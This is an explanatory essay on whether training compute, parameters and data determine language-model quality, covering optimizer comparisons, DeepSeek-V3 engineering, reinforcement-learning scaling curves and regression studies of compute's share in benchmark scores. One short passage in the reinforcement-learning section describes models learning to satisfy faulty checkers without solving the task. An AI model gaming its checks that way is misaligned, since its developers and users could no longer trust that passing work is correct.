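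### Spikes, rounding and leaks

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss during training. Sometimes the loss soon falls again, but sometimes engineers have to return to a saved copy of the network and discard the training done since. When Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, scaled up Muon, training became unstable because the scores that determine how strongly tokens attend to one another grew far too large. The company's solution, MuonClip, shrinks the weights responsible when the scores pass a limit. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Moonshot then trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

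Number formats can cause problems too. Many developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that saves memory and time but keeps only two or three significant digits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.0078 apart, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves the weight unchanged. This is why developers often keep a more precise copy of the weights, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla. A common 8-bit format can double a chip's peak speed, but its neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.125 apart.

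A mixture-of-experts design may accidentally leak information about future tokens that a large network can exploit but a small one cannot. If each expert picks the tokens it processes by comparing scores across the whole passage, whether it picks an early token depends partly on later ones, so the choice reveals a little about the text the network is supposed to predict.

A large network that relies on clues from later tokens fails when it has to write text, because those tokens do not yet exist. The faulty training run has the same parameter count, dataset size and compute as a correct one, and a curve fitted to small runs will not predict the failure.

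### How much a better optimizer is worth

AdamW, the version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step, was the standard optimizer for most of the past decade. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. An ordinary update to this matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon makes the update about equally strong in every direction, so the network also learns from the weaker signals.

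A study from Moonshot reported that Muon needed half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that such claims were due in large part to poor tuning of the competing optimizers. Several earlier papers had compared their new optimizers with AdamW set to a learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only that learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a network of 100 million parameters, as large a gain as many of the papers had reported for their new optimizers.

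Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on networks with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer by varying one setting at a time until further changes gave no meaningful improvement. After this tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW, and Muon's advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer improved average scores on standard tests (66.98, compared with 67.15 for AdamW). A curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

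Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disputed the decline. They adapted µP to Muon, reduced weight decay in proportion to width, and found a steady gain of about 1.4.

| Test | Parameters | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's study | 400 million to 1.5 billion | 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | at most 1.4, falling to 1.1 |
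| Qiu and colleagues, with rules adapted to Muon | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 throughout |
| Qiu and colleagues, with a rule suited to AdamW | 1.4 billion | below 1.1 |

The last two rows compare the same optimizer under different rules for scaling its settings. On a chart, the badly scaled version would seem to have a worse exponent, even though Muon's own effect may be constant.

This probably explains part of the disagreement. When Wen and colleagues moved to larger networks, they adjusted weight decay for AdamW but only the learning rate for Muon, because their small-scale tests suggested Muon needed no other changes. At 1.2 billion parameters, they checked their predicted settings against a full search only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon loses much of its advantage if weight decay does not fall as width increases. But the two groups also used different training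 text and batch sizes, and neither tested networks above 1.4 billion parameters, so Muon's advantage in frontier models remains uncertain.

Even a reliable saving in compute may not save time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. When the researchers compared training time instead, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's reference code took up more than half of the time. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced the extra computation to less than 10%, which means that much of the slowdown comes from the software. Muon was also more sensitive to the choice of settings. With Muon, picking one of the candidate settings at random gave results 13.7% worse than the best on average, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

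A lower pretraining loss also doesn't guarantee a better finished model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had been pretrained with Muon or AdamW. The Muon models did better when pretraining had used little data, but the AdamW models did better once it had used enough. Larger models reached the reversal at fewer tokens per parameter. The reversal would matter most for models trained far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, as many are.

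### Turning chips into training compute

The totals count arithmetic operations, but a developer buys or rents chips. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a training run achieves. Chips lose time when they wait for data from memory or other chips, and when hardware fails. If one company achieves 40% utilization and a rival 20% on identical clusters, the first gets twice as much training compute in the same time. With a compute exponent of one sixth, that would lower the reducible loss by about 11%.

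The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes such engineering in unusual detail. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, or about 54 days. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for the Chinese market.

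These figures allow an estimate of utilization. The rule C = 6ND, counting only the active parameters, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing that by the GPU time gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35% of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. But DeepSeek did most of its large multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, and utilization was 17% of that peak, which is twice as high. Both estimates are slightly low because the rule omits some of the work in attention.

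The slow connections were a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model, which constantly sends tokens to experts on other machines. DeepSeek found that this communication would take about as long as the computation. Its engineers wrote a schedule that let the chips process one group of tokens while sending another, which removed nearly all the delay. Without the overlap, the same training run could have taken almost twice as long.

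To use 8-bit numbers without ruining the model, DeepSeek gave each small block of values its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. DeepSeek also reported that the run had no loss spikes it could not recover from and never had to be restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

The widely quoted cost of V3, $5.576 million, is the price of 2.788 million GPU hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. It covers the final run, including post-training, though Wen and colleagues put pretraining at more than 95% of the total. It leaves out salaries, the cost of buying the cluster, and DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs with different architectures, algorithms and data. It is therefore much too low as an estimate of what a newcomer would spend to produce V3 from scratch.

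Kimi K2, described in Moonshot's 2025 report, has a similar architecture to V3 and used about 10% less training compute by the same rule, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. But Moonshot changed several important parts of the recipe. It replaced AdamW with its own version of Muon and did not use DeepSeek's communication schedule, which would have needed too much memory for a model with a trillion stored parameters. It stored some values as 8-bit numbers but calculated at higher precision, because its early tests had suggested that 8-bit calculation could harm the model.

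### Whether recipes become commodities themselves

A defender of the commodity assumption can accept all of this and reply that recipes spread. Researchers publish their methods and code, and once every developer has the same recipe, total parameters, compute and data again determine whose model is better.

The history of Muon supports this reply. Within about a year of its release, Moonshot had used it to train a model with a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the later models that used it. Smaller groups have also adopted it. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes an open project to build Portuguese language models, which tested Muon on 25 billion tokens. The size of the updates that training called for varied much less from step to step than with AdamW alone (a volatility of 0.077 against 0.191), and the project used Muon for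 its full run.

Other parts of the recipe have spread just as widely. The Chinchilla ratio is public, anyone can install the software for µP, and the groups behind most of the comparisons above have released their code. Good settings are also partly predictable. Wen and colleagues used results from smaller networks to choose AdamW's settings for a network with 1.2 billion parameters, and its loss was within 0.003 of the best they found by searching at that size.

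Publication also spreads mistakes. Kaplan's mistaken rule for dividing compute guided developers for two years, and the learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe distorted the results of a series of optimizer papers. The same may be happening with Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* advises readers to scale Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's, a rule that Moonshot's study had used. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to adjust the learning rate as networks get wider. Kimi K2 was trained with the rule and is still an excellent model, but a better rule might have required less compute.

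Scaling up a published method can also take a lot more work. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) lists several changes researchers made to get Muon to work in large models. They added weight decay, adjusted the size of the updates, introduced MuonClip for stability and reduced the communication between chips. Someone who copied the optimizer in 2024 would have had to discover these changes or wait for others to publish them.

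Developers share the least about their largest training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the settings of their current models, the software that runs their clusters or the experiments that failed. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published far more, but reports on successful runs still leave out most of what engineers learned from the failed ones. Recipes do seem to become common knowledge eventually, but the leading developers can move on to new ones in the meantime. A rival with the same inputs that relies on published methods may therefore only be able to match last year's models.

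## Reinforcement learning: whether its compute buys predictable gains

Developers have had years to test and correct their recipes for pretraining. Reinforcement learning on language models is newer, and its compute has grown very quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for the earlier o1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) called the way developers scaled this compute "more art than science". If total parameters, compute and data determine results, a developer should be able to predict the gains from another tenfold increase in compute before making it.

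### How a model learns from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from text it produces itself. The developer gives the model a task, such as a maths problem, and collects several attempts, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A checker, usually a program, scores every attempt. The training software adjusts the parameters so that tokens in successful attempts become more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

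Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. A checker gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the average score is −0.5. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each attempt with the average for its group. Each correct attempt is 1.5 above the average and each wrong one is 0.5 below it, so training strengthens a correct attempt three times as much as it weakens a wrong one. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a bad step in a successful solution also becomes more likely.

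If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all 16 fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem can therefore be useless while the model is too weak to solve it, become useful once the model sometimes succeeds, and stop being useful once the model always does.

### Tasks, environments and checkers

The "data" for this kind of training consists of tasks and ways to score them. A task that takes several steps also needs an environment, which is the software the model acts in. For a coding agent, this might be a set of files, a command line and some tests. People have to build all of this or write a program that does.

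The number of tokens is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from such data. In most of the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, an attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens but received only one verdict, right or wrong. Each training step used 768 attempts, so it could involve more than 10 million tokens but supplied only 768 verdicts. Longer attempts would add tokens without adding verdicts. In pretraining, by contrast, every token is a separate test of the model's prediction.

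Checkers can also be faulty. A program that compares answers may reject a correct answer in an unusual format, and a weak set of tests may accept code that does not solve the problem. The model then learns to satisfy the faulty checker, and extra compute makes it better at this. This may affect the model's safety as well as its ability.

The variety of training data matters as well as its quantity. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean several things: collecting more attempts in the same environment, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with new rules. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied these separately. At all three model sizes tested, performance improved fastest with the number of environments, more slowly with tasks and slowest with attempts. When there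 were few environments, adding tasks barely improved performance.

More environments bring diminishing returns too. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score in four areas of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models on artificial tool-use tasks and found a formula that predicts how well such models handle new tasks. This supports the forecasting reading of the commodity assumption, but the formula requires the composition of the data as well as the amount. As data budgets grew, increasing the variety of tools and databases helped more than adding tasks.

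Developers already pay for reinforcement-learning environments. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites a report by Scale AI that nearly half of the company's new model-training projects involved them.

### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the most extensive public study of how reinforcement learning scales. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and regularly measured the pass rate on them, which is the share of attempts that gave the right answer. They fitted the results to

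R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute in GPU-hours and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is less regular.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. The method also worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model, where the researchers fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted performance up to 45,000. That model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so the performance reached with a given amount of compute depends heavily on the starting model.

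Some engineering choices changed the ceiling. The most striking was the numerical precision of the network's last layer. In a typical run, 64 GPUs generated attempts and 16 others updated the parameters. The two groups ran different software, so the same network gave slightly different token probabilities on each. Training relies on the ratio between those probabilities, so small mismatches can distort the updates. Calculating the last layer in 32-bit numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The formula for turning scores into parameter updates also had a large effect.

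Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. For example, continuously updating the model on the GPUs that generate its responses reduced chips' idle time and made training much more efficient, but raised the ceiling only slightly.

A difference in ceilings undermines the commodity assumption more than the differences found in pretraining do. In pretraining, a developer with an inferior method can usually match a better one by using more compute, but if a reinforcement learning recipe really levels off at 0.52, no amount of compute will take it to 0.61.

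However, the ceilings are less fixed than this suggests. The researchers combined their best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. The ceiling barely changed in any of these tests, and most of the differences were in efficiency. Even returning to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it did hurt the larger one. Several of the choices seem to protect against the same instabilities, so a developer may need only some of them.

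### When the early leader has the lower ceiling

A recipe that looks better in a short test can be worse in a long one. Khatri and colleagues trained the same model with two limits on the length of an attempt, about 14,000 tokens and about 32,000. The shorter limit gave a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours, a steepness of 1.92 and a ceiling of 0.610. The longer one gave 11,272, 1.89 and 0.645. If both runs start from a pass rate of 30%, an assumption made here to complete the example, the formula gives these results:

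| GPU-hours | Pass rate, shorter attempts | Pass rate, longer attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

The longer attempts overtake the shorter ones in pass rate at about 35,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the recipe with the lower ceiling, which would still be 7 points ahead at 16,000. Larger batches also started slowly but had a higher ceiling.

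Fitting the curve is supposed to prevent this mistake, but the estimated ceiling depends on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the first half of the researchers' 100,000-hour run predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-shaped curve put the ceiling at 0.645, which agreed much better with the rest of the run. Repeated runs of one recipe gave ceilings up to 0.015 apart, so the researchers treat differences below about 0.02 as noise.

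### How well the curves have held up

The best evidence from 2026 supports short forecasts within a training run more than claims about the limit of the run's performance. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted curves to the results, then continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The curves predicted results reliably on maths tests but less reliably on coding and planning, and results on individual tests were harder to predict than their average.

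They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two formulas were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the simpler formula, while a model trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A developer could not have told from the early results which model would level off.

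Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, concluded that researchers cannot reliably identify a ceiling unless the run is long enough to approach it. They studied chess because they could control all the data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct. The loss at the end of pretraining predicted performance after reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more pretraining tokens improved faster. A smaller test with a 1-billion-parameter language model on maths showed the same pattern.

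These results connect the two kinds of scaling law, though mainly in a small and artificial setting. They also show that the best division of compute changes with the budget. For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

The S-shaped curve has also fitted training on mathematical proofs. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the estimated ceiling varied by only 1.1% when researchers randomly removed half of the data points. The estimate is stable, but its accuracy is unknown because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

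Much longer forecasts have succeeded outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used smaller experiments to predict how game-playing networks would perform with up to 100 times the compute. They had to measure performance with Elo ratings, as used to rank chess players, because average game scores did not rise smoothly enough. In one of the two games, the best network size did not always grow with compute. They therefore argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments.

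Forecasting is harder still across projects with different methods. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could predict training runs from their settings, code and earlier results. The models predicted rewards better than fitted curves did, but the task remained hard, and they could not reliably identify runs that would fail. The paper's benchmark probably makes forecasting look easier than it is, since most of its curated runs come from large projects with good records.

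### Ord's case that the gains are expensive

Gains can be predictable but small for the compute they require. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning needs enormous increases in compute and helps mostly by letting models think for longer. He based this on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models.

The charts for o1 show scores on AIME, an American maths competition. Letting the model use about 100 times as much compute to answer raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. About 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. Ord read the second slope as half the first, so a 60-point gain would take 10,000 times the training compute. The rounded scores alone imply about 4,000 times, but a later chart for o3 is closer to Ord's figure, with the score rising from about 26% to 88%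 as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

Ord also separated two effects of reinforcement learning. A reasoning model does somewhat better than its predecessor with answers of the same length, but most of its advantage comes from making good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. That longer reasoning takes more compute every time the model answers. Scaling up the training itself added little compute at first because it started so small. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to the total. Once it matches pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

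Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning accounts for much of the benefit, but disputes how large and lasting the problem is. OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. The slope also depends on the recipe. In the comparison by Khatri's group, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has also fallen by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

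Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking. Comparing costs on tasks that both models can do leaves out this benefit.

Another objection concerns Ord's explanation for the shallow slope, that reinforcement learning provides far less information per unit of compute than pretraining. In the online discussion *How well does RL scale*, a commenter replied that a constant disadvantage would shift the curve without changing its slope. The curve would flatten only if the information per unit of compute kept falling during training.

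Longer attempts could have that effect, because each is still graded only once. Ord noted that the length of attempts by DeepSeek's R1 model grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. This would halve the slope. The commenter agreed with the calculation but suggested that developers could limit the length of attempts, and that better data would also help.

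Khatri's experiments support part of Ord's argument, since allowing longer attempts raised the ceiling. But the pass rate also rose substantially under a fixed limit of 14,000 tokens. Attempts can grow longer without reaching the limit, so some of this gain may still come from longer reasoning rather than better reasoning. A model's score therefore depends partly on compute spent after training, which training totals leave out, and this complicates the commodity assumption.

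### Predictable within a recipe, different between recipes

Gains from reinforcement learning are predictable in a limited sense. A developer who keeps the starting model, tasks and recipe fixed can often predict the second half of a run from the first. This is useful for deciding whether to continue the run, but it is a much shorter extrapolation than the thousandfold ones researchers have attempted for pretraining.

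There is much less evidence that teams using different recipes would get the same gains from the same compute. Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL on the same task with recipes based on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax. ScaleRL had the highest estimated performance ceiling, at 0.61, while the DeepSeek recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The curves predicted later performance well only for stable recipes.

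Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has, and the two models used different strategies most often before training. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. However, 12.7% of these later solutions used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, so training may also bring out strategies that were previously very rare.

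These recipes can spread, as pretraining recipes have. ScaleRL combines only existing methods, and anyone can now read how it does so. Tasks, environments and checkers are harder to copy when a developer keeps them private, and a rival that knows only their number cannot tell how much a model would learn from them.

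## How much of the difference between models compute explains

A controlled experiment can show that an engineering detail matters, but not how much it matters among the models that companies release. If nearly every developer already uses well-filtered text and sensible settings, those details could be worth a great deal of compute and still explain little about why one released model beats another. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to settle this with statistics in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*

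### 809 models and one equation

The three researchers, at MIT, gathered data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, and calculated its training compute as 6ND. They left out ten reasoning models, whose scores also depend on the compute they use while answering. They then fitted the equation

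ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising even though a score cannot exceed 100%. The coefficient β is the increase in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The term δ depends on which of three periods a model came out in, so it captures improvements that all developers share. The term ν depends on the developer. Ten well-known developers each have their own value, and the rest fall into three groups by the size of their models. The term ε is the remainder for each individual model.

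The estimate for β is 0.789. Ten times the compute therefore raises a model's score from 30% to about 48%, or from 80% to about 90%. Dividing any other term by β and raising 10 to the result converts that term into a compute multiplier. For example, δ is 0.692 for models released after June 2024, compared with those released before October 2023. Since 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5, the later models needed on average 7.5 times less compute to get the same score.

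Compute efficiency varied more between developers than between release periods. Nvidia and Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as the group of small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. This developer advantage is the "secret sauce" of the title. Efficiency also varied widely between models from the same company. After adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. At equal compute, that is the difference between scoring 60% and scoring 30%.

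### A third of the variation, but most of the top score

Across all 809 models, differences in compute explain 32% of the variation in scores. Developer and release period together explain about 21%, most of it due to the developer. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models.

The results are very different for the best models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute accounts for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the earliest period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the latest.

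These percentages measure different things. The 32% is a share of the differences among the 809 models, many of which used similar amounts of compute. The 77% and 88% are each a share of one model's score, and the top models tend to have used an enormous amount of compute. Similarly, hours of practice might explain little of the difference between members of a chess club but most of the difference between a grandmaster and a beginner.

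The breakdown of a single score also depends on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both 77% and 88% if compute is counted from about 10¹⁸ operations, probably near the smallest model in the data. Counting from 10²¹ operations would give 62% and 84%. The change from one top model to the next does not depend on the starting point, which cancels out. The table gives this change in log-odds, along with the change between the smallest models from the major developers that scored at least 15%.

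| Source of the change | Top model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. By this estimate, the growth in compute alone would have raised the score by more than that. GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected from its compute, developer and release date. At the lower level of ability, Nvidia's Minitron 4B slightly outscored Google's Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. If models from small developers are included, the reduction in compute is nearly 8,000-fold.

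Taken at face value, the results support the commodity assumption at the frontier, where a developer needs far more compute than its predecessors had to get the best score in the world. They count against it elsewhere, because better methods let a developer match last year's score with much less compute.

### Where the figures are weakest

Most entries in the data are adapted versions of other models. The data include 770 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but these derive from only 211 base models. Each adapted version is counted as having roughly the same compute as the model it started from, so compute cannot explain why two versions of one base model differ. The 32% is therefore probably too low for models that developers trained from scratch. Among 122 models from the major developers, compute explains 45%. The comparison behind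 the 61-fold advantage is also strange, because many small developers were adapting somebody else's model.

The data are least informative about the companies of most interest. The developer terms for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI correspond to multipliers of about 10, 9 and 13. Their standard errors are almost as large as the terms, so the regression cannot show whether these companies had any lasting advantage beyond their compute.

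For 16 models whose developers keep training compute secret, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which implied about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5. If the true figure was a tenth of that, the contribution of compute to the rise in the top score would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and GPT-4.5 would look less inefficient.

The researchers repeated the analysis without the 16 models and still found that compute drove progress at the frontier. In this version, the last top model is DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5 to the change in log-odds. (The appendix gives the total change as 2.5, but the two scores imply 1.8.) However, the paper's figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10²⁵·⁸ operations, seems to count all stored parameters, not just the active ones. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. With the same coefficients,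 compute then contributes about 0.5, just over a quarter of the improvement. Overcounting may also explain why DeepSeek came out as the least efficient of the major developers, despite its reputation for efficiency.

The value of β matters just as much. Among the major developers' models, β was 1.10 for those below the median compute and 0.47 for those above it. With β at 0.47, compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, rather than more than the full 2.5. The shared progress among the larger models then corresponds to a multiplier of about 51 instead of 7.5. This group has only 61 models, and random errors in the compute estimates would make β look smaller than it is, so the true figures may lie between these two sets of estimates.

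Skill and compute also tend to go together, because a company that can afford a bigger cluster can hire better engineers and pay for better data. The developer term controls for differences between developers that stay constant over the period. But if a company's methods improve faster than everyone else's while its training runs are growing, the regression attributes the resulting gains to compute.

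An error in the other direction affects small models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the usual accounts of training compute leave the teacher out. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. The compute in the table is enough for only about 100 billion training tokens, so it almost certainly excludes the compute used to train the original. Microsoft's Phi models learned largely from synthetic text written by other models. The two developers with the highest efficiency were therefore among those whose compute was most likely to be understated.

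The results also depend on the benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute accounted for 75% of the first top score and 73% of the last. Shared progress rose to a factor of 11, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models widened from 41-fold to 186-fold. Some developers had probably trained specifically for mathematics. Adding the ten reasoning models back to the MMLU-Pro data also made progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the period in which reinforcement learning became a major part of training.

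Better data probably won't overturn the finding that compute mattered a great deal at the frontier, because compute grew so much. The exact share of the difference between models that compute explains is much less certain.

### The best result for a given budget

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a developer can do with a given amount of compute. An average over all developers would include many who used their compute poorly. The paper uses about 5,000 existing evaluations and some 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, it estimates the score that 98% of finished models fall below, as an S-shaped function of the base model's pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ operations, this score was 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction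 following.

To see whether the boundary moves over time, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary kept rising on mathematics and shifted slightly on instruction-following.

This stability is less impressive than it sounds. Only 2% of models are supposed to exceed the boundary, so an error of 2 points could mean that twice as many newer models exceeded it as expected. Most of the periods were also only three months long. If methods improve threefold in a year, they improve by a factor of 1.3 in three months, which would raise a score near 50% by about 2 points, given the β that Mertens and colleagues estimated. The boundary could therefore look stable from one quarter to the next even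 if progress over several years were rapid.

Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, whereas the boundary for finished models rose fairly steadily with compute. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but they were far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, where scores depended heavily on post-training. Post-training therefore makes relatively little difference on MMLU-Pro, Mertens and colleagues' main benchmark, which probably makes compute look more important in their results.

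Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts a base model's score. This fits a moderate version of the commodity assumption, in which total parameters, compute and data determine what a competent developer can achieve. It supports the replication reading less, because the boundary is defined so that almost all finished models fall below it.

### How fast methods improve

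If the same compute achieves more every year, a forecast based on totals goes out of date sooner the faster methods improve. Researchers usually express this improvement as a yearly compute multiplier. Epoch AI collected estimates by Ho and colleagues, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works. Scher and Epoch AI give 80% intervals, and the other ranges below are 95% intervals or spreads across models.

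| Estimate | Central yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

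The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while most of the later ones include some gains from post-training. Targeted training text and distillation can also inflate gains measured on benchmarks. Estimates based on loss tend to be lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

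One method is to pick a level of ability, find the model that reaches it with the least compute each year, and draw a line through the points, but there are often only a few points. Another is to fit a statistical model of compute, ability and time, which usually assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given moment. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one of the estimates as much as nine times too high.

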